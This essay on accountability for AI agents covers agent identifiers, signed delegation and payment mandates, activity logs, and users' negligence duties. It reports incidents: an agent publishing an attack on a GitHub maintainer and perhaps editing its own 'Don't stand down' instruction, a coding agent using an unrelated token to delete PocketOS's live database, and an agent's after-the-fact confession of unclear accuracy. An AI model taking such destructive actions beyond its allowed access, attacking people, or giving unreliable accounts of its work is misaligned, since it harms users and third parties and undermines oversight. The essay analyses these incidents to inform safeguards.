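Shambaugh asked this person to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He still calls them "anonymous and unverifiable". The statement appeared on the agent's blog, which shows little more than that its writer could publish there.

The same week, the news site Ars Technica ran an article about the attack with invented quotations from Shambaugh. The site admitted that AI had generated them, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh sees this as accountability working, because readers knew whom to be unhappy with. He wants laws that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and that require platforms to enforce this.

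### What an agent identifier contains

GitHub could see an account, and each model company presumably had a customer, but an outsider could not connect these records. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier more like an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history.

The proposed ID has two parts, a unique identifier and a set of attributes, meaning any information that could help someone deal with the agent. It is attached to an "instance", which is roughly one user's session with an AI system, rather than to the whole product. Two instances of the same product can behave very differently because their users gave different instructions or because somebody has hijacked one. The first half of the identifier would name the system and the second half the instance. The tentatively suggested attributes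 are the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and links to any agents that created this one or were created by it.

The company running the agent would issue the agent's ID and send it with each request to a website. Auditors and regulators could obtain the ID later from the website's records. The ID wouldn't normally include the user's name. A website operator with a complaint would give the ID to the company, which could stop the agent and look up the customer.

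An ID is useful only if the website can tell that it is genuine. Encrypted connections protect against somebody altering an ID in transit, and digital signatures protect against somebody inventing one and attributing it to a reputable company. Somebody could also copy a real ID onto a different agent. To prevent this, the company has to tie the ID to what a particular agent sends, as existing standards tie a photograph or video to a record of where it came from.

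A genuine ID can still contain false or useless claims. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A "safe agent" badge could likewise end up on the less trustworthy agents if the worst developers were the keenest to buy it.

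Websites have some ways to identify visitors, but these don't reliably identify an agent across different websites. Several people can share an IP address, and the address may change. A login at one website doesn't help another recognise the same agent.

### A signed permission for one hotel room

The hotel in the overnight case would want to know which agent was calling and whether a real guest had allowed it to book. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe a credential that could show that a guest had given permission.

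They build on two technologies that people use every day. OAuth 2.0 lets one service use another on a person's behalf, as when a calendar app reads an itinerary from an airline. Its designers needed that access to continue while the person was offline, which suits an absent user. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is. The scheme has four steps:

1. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token identifying the user.
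2. The user registers the agent with the provider. A second token describes the agent and can carry the kind of ID that Chan and colleagues propose. The agent's developer could arrange this automatically when the user sets the agent up.
3. The user signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.
4. The agent presents its tokens to a website, which verifies them before granting access.

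Suppose the overnight user had been willing to pay up to $200 a night. The credential might have looked like this:

| Part | Contents | What the hotel's system checks |
|---|---|---|
| User's token | A reference to the user's account with the identity provider | The provider's signature |
| Agent's token | The product, its version and the number of this instance | That the provider has this agent on record |
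| Task | One room, one guest, three nights from Tuesday | That the booking matches |
| Limit | $200 a night including tax, with free cancellation | The room's price and terms |
| Validity | From 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., with an address for checking whether the user has withdrawn permission | The time, and that the permission still stands |
| User's signature | Covers the task, limit and validity, and digital fingerprints of both tokens | That the user signed and nobody has changed anything since |

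With this credential, the hotel's system would have rejected a booking at $450 a night. South and colleagues also compare their scheme to the agreed security procedures in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Guests and hotels seldom agree on such a procedure today, but a credential that both sides' software supported could serve as one.

The real user set no limit, so a credential that accurately recorded "a good hotel" would have allowed the $450 booking. The user's signature would also have given the hotel better evidence than a login does. The scheme therefore helps most if the software asks for the missing details before the user goes to bed. South and colleagues suggest having an AI model turn the user's instructions into precise rules for the user to review. If the user asked for an agent to "tidy the shared work files", the model might propose letting the agent move and rename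 files but not delete them.

Like Singapore's IMDA, they prefer fixed controls, in their case on which files, accounts and websites an agent can reach. A rule for what counts as tidying is much harder to write. They accept that users may miss errors in the translation, which seems likely given how few people notice other problems with agents.

Under the full procedure, the user may also have to log in again for each new service, much as they would authorise each account in an email program. A user who is asleep can't do that when the agent finds a hotel website at 3 a.m. The agent could present its credential without this step, but the hotel would be less sure that the permission was still current.

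### Paying for things while asleep

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies a similar idea to purchases. Its basic document is a mandate, a cryptographically signed record of what the buyer has approved. More than 60 companies backed AP2's launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

If the buyer is present, they can approve the final basket. For an absent buyer, the payment processor Worldline gives the example of someone who wants a new pair of limited-edition trainers for less than €250 as soon as they go on sale next Tuesday. The buyer signs one detailed mandate in advance. When the trainers go on sale, the agent uses the mandate to create the other documents and complete the purchase.

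Worldline's example uses the protocol's original terminology. The current AP2 specification has a Checkout Mandate for what the buyer is getting and a linked Payment Mandate for the money, each with a receipt. The payments company Eco explains that when a buyer is present, a separate screen that no AI agent controls has to display the terms for signature. Otherwise an agent could show the buyer one price and submit another. The seller then checks that the mandate matches the checkout it created.

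This would be harder for many purchases than it is for the trainers. The buyer named the product, the shop, the day and the maximum price, and a computer can check all of these. A computer can also check that a hotel room costs less than $200, but not that the hotel is good. A mandate could have prevented the overnight user's overspending, but it could not have stopped an agent from booking a cheap room above a nightclub.

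Worldline says that a signed mandate gives the seller "cryptographic certainty" that the agent has authority. That certainty covers only the signature, since somebody might have stolen the means of signing, or the user might have signed without reading. AP2's documentation raises the question of who is accountable if an agent makes a fraudulent or incorrect purchase. The mandates and receipts can be evidence in that dispute, but banks and courts still have to decide who bears the loss.

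Mandates could also affect how the European refund rule for unexpectedly high charges applies. An advance mandate with only a price cap arguably leaves the exact amount open, which the rule requires for a refund. But someone who has approved anything under €250 can hardly claim that a charge of €240 was unexpectedly high.

### What the standards cover

Much of the technology these schemes need already exists. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes OAuth 2.0, and the OpenID Foundation publishes OpenID Connect. The World Wide Web Consortium has a standard for signed digital credentials, which South and colleagues consider better for privacy but harder to run at scale.

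*AI Identity* (2026), a survey published in April, found that no technical standard covered a delegation from start to finish. It also found no federal law on AI identity in the United States. The AI AGENT Act, which would create a registration scheme, was still a bill in mid-October.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report for the Australian government, still listed agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure. It distinguishes agents that all belong to one organisation, agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. One organisation can give all its agents IDs and refuse to deal with any that lack them. On the open internet, where Shambaugh met Rathbun, no central authority can require IDs.

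Some agents identify themselves by sending a product name with each request, but an impostor can send the same name. South and colleagues consider the name insufficient because a website can't verify it.

### Where the trail breaks

An agent that signs in with its user's own password may look exactly like the user. In an example from South and colleagues, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor who can watch the video in a patient's file, but the agent can read only text. It recommends a diagnosis without using the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it may not have used all the information. A separate credential for the agent could have prompted the portal to have a human review the video.

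Even a separate digital key proves only that somebody has it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that the key doesn't prove who is physically running the agent or that the agent's code is unchanged. The paper describes a working prototype that checks the person's biometrics, keeps identity records on a blockchain and produces mathematical proof of which program ran. This would make it harder to steal an identity or swap the agent's code, but people could still lend their IDs to others.

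Several employees might also share the consultancy's agent. Chan and colleagues define an instance by its initial user, so if one employee started a session in the afternoon and at 11 p.m. a colleague added the instruction to tidy the files, the ID might lead to the wrong person. It would be safer to issue a new delegation for each instruction, signed by whoever gave it. South and colleagues already propose separate credentials for the same person's work and private tasks, so that an agent can't use a client's documents to fill in a personal form.

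Agents can also create other agents. Chan and colleagues imagine a fraudster whose agent starts several more, perhaps with different companies, to make scam phone calls. If every new agent's ID links back to the first one, the police can follow the links to the fraudster. An ordinary OAuth token doesn't provide these links. A determined user could avoid them by copying one agent's instructions into a new session. A company also can't see that a customer has combined its agent with a competitor's.

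Each agent in the chain also has to pass the permission to the next. In South and colleagues' scheme, an agent that receives a request from another agent replies with its own precise version of the limits, such as read-only access to two columns of a table. Either the user or the first agent then approves this version. If the user is asleep, the first agent would have to approve it, so a misunderstanding between the two agents could go unnoticed until morning.

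All these schemes rely on somebody to issue the ID. The most obvious gap, as Rathbun shows, is that people who run agents on their own machines can choose not to get one. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic service for such people, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for small websites to get security certificates. Websites could encourage people to use it by limiting what agents without IDs can do, but they would first have to recognise those agents, and tests that distinguish humans from software are increasingly unreliable. Chan and colleagues also think agents without IDs should still have some access, because otherwise people who run their own software would be locked out or forced to use a large company's.

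A scheme like this would catch careless owners more often than malicious ones, but it may still be worthwhile. It was fairly clear from Rathbun's profile that it was an AI agent, and its owner eventually answered a public appeal. Such an owner might well have registered the agent if GitHub had asked.

### Tracing an agent without naming its user

If every agent had to display its user's name, Shambaugh would have known whom to contact, but other people would be less safe. An employee who used an agent to help expose wrongdoing at work, for example, would be identifiable. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity can hinder whistleblowing, discourage people from expressing new ideas and threaten their personal safety. Shambaugh found clues to the location and background of the person behind Rathbun, but kept them to himself because he didn't think a witch hunt would help.

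An ID can also harm privacy without containing a name. If an agent shows the same ID to every website, companies can use it to track the agent across sites, as they track people with cookies. An agent that runs for months could reveal a lot about its user's preferences. Advertisers and political campaigns might then target that agent to influence what it buys or recommends. Under the scheme that South and colleagues propose, the identity provider could build a similar profile of the user, because websites verify tokens with the provider.

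Pseudonyms can reduce these risks. An identity provider can give each website a different name for the same user, so a hotel and a pharmacy can't compare records. Some credentials let a user prove one fact, for example that a real person is behind the agent, without revealing anything else. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's real name and release it only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

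Separate pseudonyms remove one of the main benefits of an ID. If GitHub banned an agent for attacking people, the agent could join another website under a different pseudonym, and its victims on the two websites might never realise that the same agent had attacked them. Only the provider or intermediary could connect the two pseudonyms, so everyone would have to trust that company to resist hackers and improper government demands. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name, and on what grounds.

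Outsiders could reasonably ask for less information when less is at stake. A hotel needs a valid payment and proof that the guest authorised the booking, but it doesn't need to know where else the agent has been. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified for agents that make large payments or contact people. For those agents, an intermediary could hold the user's real name and disclose it under a court order. On the first day, though, Shambaugh most needed a way to reach someone who could stop the agent. An intermediary could have passed on a message without revealing any name.

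### Whom to ask, and who was at fault

An agent's ID, like a car's number plate, can identify the registered owner without showing who was using it. Chan and colleagues think it can still be useful to link an agent to a person or company that isn't fully responsible, since a manager or an employer may share the blame. They also warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, because somebody could use a stolen ID for a crime, and its rightful owner might lack the money or expertise to show what had happened.

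In the overnight case, an ID would have led the hotel or the client to the user. The user could then have pointed to the consultancy or the developer.

Shambaugh had the same difficulty even after somebody claimed Rathbun as their agent. He put the odds at 75% that the agent had written the attack without anyone ordering or approving it, 20% that the person had ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human had written the post or prompted it in an ordinary chat. Knowing the person's name would barely have changed these odds.

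The first possibility doesn't settle who was at fault either. The text file that defined the agent's personality included the line "Don't stand down" and an instruction to push back against people who tried to bully it. If the person wrote those lines, the attack was a foreseeable result of their instructions. But the agent could edit the file, and the person said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. To find out who was responsible for the lines, Shambaugh would have needed the file's history and the messages between the person and the agent, but he had only the record of the agent's actions on GitHub.

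## What can activity logs prove, and who should read them?

Shambaugh could see what the agent Rathbun had done on GitHub, but not the instructions behind its actions. An activity log is a time-stamped record of what an agent did, with what inputs and under whose authority, so it should hold both. An accident in April 2026 helps show what such records can settle, because the customer and one of its suppliers both published detailed accounts.

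### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April its coding agent, Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this it needed an API token, which works like a password between programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single command, which deleted the volume and the live customer database on it in nine seconds.

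On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog that the company later recovered all the data (*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

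The two companies agree about what happened and which permission the agent used. Their accounts include the same command, and both companies say Railway's system ran it immediately because the token was valid. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) adds that the token was long-lived, covered the whole account and came from a developer's machine.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about what the token should have allowed. Crane says PocketOS created it to add and remove web domains, and that every Railway token effectively has full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to pick. Both accounts are partly true. A token for the staging environment might have saved the live database, but none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is just for managing domains. Railway's records can show how much access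 this token had, but not how much Crane's team thought it had.

It was also unclear at first whether the backups had survived. Crane believed the recent backups had been deleted with the volume, as Railway's documentation suggested. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps disaster backups elsewhere, and that the delete command had made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen.

### Who should have prevented it

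Three companies could have prevented the deletion. PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands. Railway gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but deleted the volume immediately if a program sent the request.

Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that many people online blamed Crane. Tom's Hardware thought Railway's post appeared to admit some fault. The missing delay is the hardest of these failures to excuse, because Railway had already built a delay for people using its website.

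A fuller record would have helped a little. Neither account includes Cursor's log of the session, which might show whether its guardrail checked the command and let it through, or never ran. But even with a complete log, somebody has to decide beforehand whether customers should have to check what a token allows or hosting companies should assume that they won't. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability to particular roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend entirely on identifying one decisive actor afterwards.

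### The agent's confession

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. The agent replied that it had guessed the command would affect only the staging environment, hadn't checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this reply "the agent on the record, in writing".

The confession is much weaker evidence than the command. A language model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. By then the conversation included the deletion and a demand for an explanation. The confession might accurately describe what led to the deletion, or it might be a plausible story the model composed afterwards.

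An investigator can check some of the confession. PocketOS's instructions would show whether anybody had asked for a deletion, and its settings would show which rules the agent had. One rule the agent quoted prohibits destructive "git commands", which act on a project's code and its history. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the agent confessed to breaking a rule that, read literally, didn't cover what it had done. An investigator can't use the command to check the agent's claim that it "guessed".

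Notes that an agent writes before it acts are better evidence than notes it writes afterward, because it can't fit them to the outcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record these earlier notes, including the plans an agent rejected. But they are still the model's own description of its reasons, and they can run to thousands of words per action. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that AI agents, unlike human agents, can record their activities automatically, yet remain black boxes.

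### What a useful entry holds

In the overnight case, the client would learn little new from a log that contained only "214 files deleted". The invented entry below is more useful. Several of its fields come from a record format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide to building agents.

| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3:07:12 a.m. | The order of events |
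| Agent | File-sorting agent, with its version and instance number | Which software acted |
| User | The employee's work account | Whose task it was |
| Instruction | "Tidy the shared work files", 11:02 p.m. | Whether anyone asked for a deletion |
| Permission used | "Allow all actions", which the user switched on in May | Why the software let the action through |
| Approval | Not requested | Whether a person had a chance to refuse |
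| Action | Permanently delete a client's folder, 214 files | What the agent did |
| Outcome | Completed, no copy in the recycle bin | Whether anyone can undo it |
| Delegated by | The user's main agent, step 41 | How the action connects to the user's request |

The user can tell from the permission field whether they had allowed every action or the software had misjudged the deletion as low-risk. The main agent had passed the tidying to a second agent, so without the last field the log would show the second agent deleting files but not why that agent had started.

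*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an investigator needs to know: what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. It also proves that if a log leaves out a field that a rule depends on, nobody can use the log to check whether the agent followed that rule, however many entries there are. For example, if the consultancy required approval for deletions, its log would need an approval field. An empty field wouldn't be enough, because it could mean either that the agent didn't ask or that nobody recorded the answer.

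The log should also record failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. If the log shows only the sent email, an investigator can't tell whether the agent was evading the rule.

### Two halves of the record

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) discuss three ways to find out what agents are doing: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They suggest that both the company that runs the agent, which they call the "deployer", and the companies whose tools the agent uses could keep logs. For a consumer product such as Dots, the deployer would usually be the developer.

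The PocketOS case shows why both are useful. Railway's system received a valid token and a command, and handled them as it would a request from an ordinary script. Railway's records alone might not have shown that an AI agent sent the command, or what the agent's task was. PocketOS and Cursor, on the customer's side, had that information.

Chan and colleagues would match the level of detail in the logs to the risk. A summary might be enough for a harmless task, while a regulator might require a full record of an agent working in a high-risk setting. Some logs would have to be kept after the agent stops running, because harm can appear late or the user may start a new agent with the old one's memory. If people run agents on their own computers, the law could take such safeguards into account when deciding what they owe.

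Later proposals put more emphasis on the user. *Right to History* (2026) argues that people need to be able to prove to others what their agents did, and that existing software limits agents but doesn't produce evidence that an outsider can verify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* would have developers build a way for users to inspect what an agent did for them. It would make deployers responsible for protecting the log, and whoever coordinates a group of agents responsible for keeping the agents' records consistent. According to Reid and colleagues, a standard called AIUC-1 already requires logging the full chain of an agent's actions.

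### What the law requires

The law is more specific about cars. California's Vehicle Code requires an autonomous car to have a separate recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, according to the text on LegiScan. The data must be read-only and kept for three years. The state approved new regulations on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires that the data be retrievable with a commercially available tool, so investigators shouldn't need the manufacturer's equipment.

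Texas also requires a recording device, under the same 2025 act that made the software the operator (Texas Legislature). Texas Transportation Code's *Recording Devices* defines this as a feature the manufacturer installs so that people can retrieve information after a collision. TxDMV describes the duty more broadly for commercial vehicles, as covering a "collision or traffic incident".

California's 30-second rule suits cars because a collision is easy to detect and its causes often occur in the last few seconds. A recorder has no comparable signal that an agent has deleted the wrong folder. Thirty seconds of data would have covered the whole deletion at PocketOS, but not the day somebody saved the token in a file. In the overnight case, it would have missed the user's instruction, which came four hours before the deletion.

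The EU's AI Act is closer to what agents need. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and both providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is long enough to notice a missing folder, but a contract dispute can easily start later. Like the Act's oversight duties, these logging duties don't apply yet and wouldn't cover the overnight agent. Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would require auditable records for everyday errands as well.

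### Reading the log at 3 a.m.

*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That is nearly 500 files a second, so software has to read the activity log first.

Nian and colleagues describe tests of one such program, Aegis, which checks each action before the agent carries it out. Aegis can allow the action, block it or hold it for a person to review. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. It typically added a delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model usually takes at least a second to respond, so the delay is not a good reason to go without a monitor.

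At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 harmless steps overnight would leave its user about 12 false alarms to deal with in the morning. That is manageable, but the perfect score on attacks probably overstates the program's accuracy, because researchers had selected the examples. An agent that misunderstands "tidy" isn't attacking anyone, and its commands may look normal. Even Anthropic's automatic reviewer missed about one in nine planted dangers.

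Chan and colleagues point out that a real-time monitor can catch only problems that are recognisable at the time, such as a broken rule or an unusually large payment. It might flag a hotel at three times the usual price, and could pause the booking until the user approved it, much as banks hold suspicious payments. It would be less likely to detect that an agent was slowly becoming biased in choosing job candidates. Somebody would have to study months of logs to find that.

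The company running the agent could do this, but its customers may not want it to. When Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024, some cloud providers offered business customers a service without logs, and Google's version deleted logs after 72 hours. Monitors can still check each action without storing it. This protects confidential data, but a customer who came back from a week's holiday to find files missing would have no record to consult.

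The user can read the log in the morning, which is useful mainly if they can still undo what happened. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to deletions by programs too. If the shared drive had had the same delay, the overnight user could have found the 3:07 entry at breakfast and restored the client's folder.

Insurers and courts would normally see the log only after someone had made a claim. But an insurer could influence what happens earlier by requiring a monitor and a proper log as a condition of cover.

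### Altered and leaked logs

A log is poor evidence if the agent can edit it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that someone who takes control of an agent could use it to erase the traces. The paper notes that a centre at NIST, the American standards agency, has called for logs that agents can't tamper with.

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of logs on a scale from 0 to 3:

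- At level 0, people can change entries without anyone noticing.
- At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- At level 2, each entry also includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain.
- At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider check the log without trusting the company that kept it.

Someone who controls an unsigned chain could change an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints. One remedy is to store a fingerprint somewhere they don't control. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain for this. None of these methods shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. Of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two protected records against undetected changes.

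If a log is missing, investigators can sometimes recover some of the information it would have held. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. In tests with four to six agents, it matched about 82% to 87% of the text to the agent that wrote it. In a separate test with all the agents' names removed, the figure was only 21% to 24%. The method also needs text to analyze, so it can't help when a folder is deleted and no text remains.

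A more complete log also does more harm if it is stolen. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a full log may contain the task, the agent's reasoning and personal data, which makes it an attractive target. At PocketOS, the delete command included the token. A log that copied the full command would have stored a working token for the company's account, and another agent might have found it in the log. It would be safer to record which token the agent used and what the token allowed, without copying the token itself.

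Chan and colleagues would also limit which records each reader can see. For example, a researcher might see only totals, while an investigator who needed a particular user's records would have to show a compelling reason, perhaps to an independent adjudicator.

### When nobody read the warning

Keeping a log can create a legal risk for a user who never opens it. Suppose the overnight agent had permanently deleted a colleague's draft two weeks earlier, and the log had recorded the deletion. The client could argue that a reasonable person would have read the entry and changed the agent's permissions. Without the log, the user could more easily have said that nobody knew the agent did such things.

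That might tempt some users to turn logging off. But without logs, they could struggle to show that they had never asked for a deletion, and a court that followed Yao's proposal could treat the missing logs as evidence against them.

Whether an unread log entry counts against the user should depend on how it reached them. It is careless to ignore the message "Your agent permanently deleted a file last night", but not to miss the same fact on line 31,000 of a technical file, especially if the developer also had the log and could have searched it automatically. In that case, the entry is better evidence against the developer than against the user.

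## Which duties can an inattentive user realistically carry?

Most of the duties that an absent user can realistically carry out come before the agent starts work or after it finishes. The law on human agents already includes some duties of this kind. Under the *Restatement* rule that Kolt discusses in *Governing AI Agents*, a principal is liable for harm caused by their carelessness in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". Of these, usually only supervision has to happen while the agent is working.

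### Ten duties and what they require

For each of these duties, the product has to provide something before anyone can fairly expect the user to perform it.

| When | Duty | Could an ordinary person do it? | What the product must provide first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Choose a suitable agent | Partly, since few people can judge software | A plain statement of what the agent is for and how it tends to fail |
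| Before | Limit its permissions | Yes, if there are few choices | Safe defaults, with deletion separate from other changes |
| Before | Limit its spending | Yes | A cap that the payment system enforces |
| Before | State forbidden actions | Yes, for obvious dangers | A fixed block, not just an instruction to the model |
| During | Stay reachable | By day, but not all night | An agent that waits when nobody answers |
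| During | Answer a rare alert | Usually, if awake | A clear warning that names the consequence |
| During | Have a way to stop the agent | Yes | A stop button that works from a phone and also halts any agents this one started |
| After | Check the results | Yes, for purchases and missing files; poorly, for hidden errors | A short list of what the agent bought, sent and deleted |
| After | Report harm | Yes | A contact address and a record to send |
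| After | Undo what is reversible | Sometimes | Delayed deletion and a visible deadline |

Setting spending and permission limits is the most useful of these duties, because the user decides once and the limits then apply to every action. It also requires no knowledge of AI, since people can usually say how much they want to spend even if they can't predict how an agent will spend it.

OpenAI's Wallet relies on approval instead. The user reviews the items and the total, then confirms the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The agent never has access to the card details, and existing card protections cover eligible disputes (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*). This suits a sleeping user, since the agent can't complete a purchase through Wallet until they wake up. But Steele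 writes that the goal is for agents to have more control eventually. If OpenAI drops the check, users will need a spending cap.

Users can easily forbid actions they already know are dangerous. The overnight user could have typed "don't delete anything" in a few seconds. But few people would think to tell an agent not to publish an attack on a stranger, which is what Rathbun did. The developer should block actions that almost no user would want, and leave users to protect the files, money and contacts they know best.

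A duty to stay reachable makes sense only when the work can't wait. Someone who lets an agent manage a rental firm's live database overnight should arrange for a person to be on call, but someone using an agent to book a hotel should be able to turn their phone off.

The duty to stop an agent becomes much stronger once the user knows that it has done harm. The *Restatement* covers this with the word "retaining", because keeping a bad assistant can be as careless as hiring one. Stopping an agent takes little skill, and a user who has read about the damage can't use inattention as an excuse.

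The duty to check results should depend on how long the user has to reverse them. If deleted files remain recoverable for 48 hours, a user who plans to be away for a week shouldn't let the agent delete files. When users check, it is fair to expect them to notice an unfamiliar charge or an empty folder, but not a subtle error in a long report. The overnight user should also have told the client promptly about the missing files, since the client might have had copies.

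### The attendant who left the barge

American judges dealt with an absent attendant long before AI agents existed. At 5 p.m. on 3 January 1944, the attendant on the barge *Anna C* left it at a pier in New York Harbor. He was still away 21 hours later, when two men from a tug carelessly adjusted its mooring lines. The barge broke loose with five others and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board the barge to notice the leak, and it sank.

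In the Second Circuit's *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), the judges divided the damage according to what the barge's absent attendant could have prevented. They thought the men from the tug would have ignored any protest from him, so the barge's owner could recover the cost of the collision in full. But he could have noticed the leak and called for help, so the owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

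The judge who wrote the opinion, Learned Hand, expressed the general rule in algebra. The owner is liable if the burden of adequate precautions (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). For a single precaution, this means a person should take it if its burden is less than the expected loss it would prevent.

Hand did not expect anyone to be on board all the time, and wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court required an attendant during daylight working hours because crews were constantly moving barges in the crowded wartime harbour. It left open whether anyone had to be on board at night.

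Hand also reviewed earlier cases in which negligence had depended on the warning signs. One court found it negligent to leave a barge unattended despite storm warnings. Another excused a vessel whose attendant had left for the night when there was no apparent danger, before a storm arose. For the user of an AI agent, the equivalent of a storm warning might be a message that the agent had deleted the wrong file the day before.

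### Is it worth checking every action?

In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 200 actions a day, and 1 in 10,000 causes $5,000 of harm. The agent therefore does harm about once every 50 days, and the expected loss is $100 a day. Reviewing every action for 15 seconds would take the user 50 minutes a day, which costs $25 if their time is worth $30 an hour.

| | No cap on losses | Each loss capped at $500 |
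|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per day | $100 | $10 |
| Saved if review catches 30% of harmful actions | $30 | $3 |
| Saved if review catches 10% | $10 | $1 |
| Cost of review per day | $25 | $25 |

Without a cap, a user should review the actions under the Hand formula if they would catch more than a quarter of the harmful ones. If the user caught them at the rate Anthropic's paid testers caught planted dangers, review would save only $13.60 a day. The saving would probably be smaller, since this user would face 200 prompts.

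With a $500 cap, even a perfect reviewer would spend $25 worth of time to save $10. Setting the cap might take a minute, or 50 cents of the user's time, and it reduces the expected loss by $90 a day. It may sometimes block a purchase the user wanted, but that is unlikely to cost close to $90 a day. So it would be careless not to set the cap, but reasonable not to review every action once it is in place.

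Occasional checks could still be worthwhile. If software picked out the ten riskiest actions each day, reviewing them would cost $1.25. A user who caught 30% of the harmful ones would save up to $3 a day even with the cap, provided the list included every harmful action.

A backup makes it much cheaper to recover when an agent deletes a client's files, a loss that a $500 spending cap can't limit.

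In practice, the probability of harm is the hardest figure to find. With these numbers, a user would have about a 30% chance of seeing no harm in 60 days, and might conclude that the agent was safe. The developer can learn much more from thousands of users. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that deployers' duty of care should rise with the information the developer gives them. Herbosch uses "deployer" broadly to include private users who choose to rely on an agent.

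The formula is also more useful for judging precautions than for deciding whether to use an agent at all. An expected loss of $100 a day is $36,500 a year, so running such an agent without a cap makes sense only if it is worth more than that to the user. Herbosch notes that a negligence rule may not discourage people from doing too much of a risky activity, even if they do it carelessly. A user who runs ten of these agents instead of one will cause about ten times as much harm, however well they set up each agent.

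### Paying only for carelessness

Under a negligence rule, a user who took every reasonable precaution owes nothing, and if nobody else was at fault, the victim bears the loss. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether this is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. Careful driving also leaves some risk to others, but a cyclist can at least see a car coming, while the client in the overnight case may not have known that the consultancy used an agent.

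Abungu (2026) would keep negligence law but make it easier for victims to establish that a defendant owed them a duty of care. Courts would use clear categories to decide whether a duty existed, then look closely at the facts to decide whether the defendant was careless and whether the carelessness caused the harm. Saving the detailed argument for those last two questions seems sensible for absent users, because what matters is whether they set the limits a reasonable person would have set.

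A more lenient proposal comes from Pearson (2026), in *Whodunit?*, who would give users a "negligence shield". A user would be liable only for recklessness, which Pearson defines as thinking of the danger and ignoring it. The shield would not protect three groups:

- people with technical expertise in AI;
- people who have already had the same AI model do similar harm under their supervision; and
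- people who deliberately use a model that is obviously designed to be dangerous.

Pearson's main reason for the shield is that ordinary people don't understand how AI works. That is a good reason not to blame them for failing to predict a model's mistakes, but they can set a spending cap without understanding how the model works. Under Pearson's definition, a user who never thought about the danger would also be better off than one who thought about it and decided it was small.

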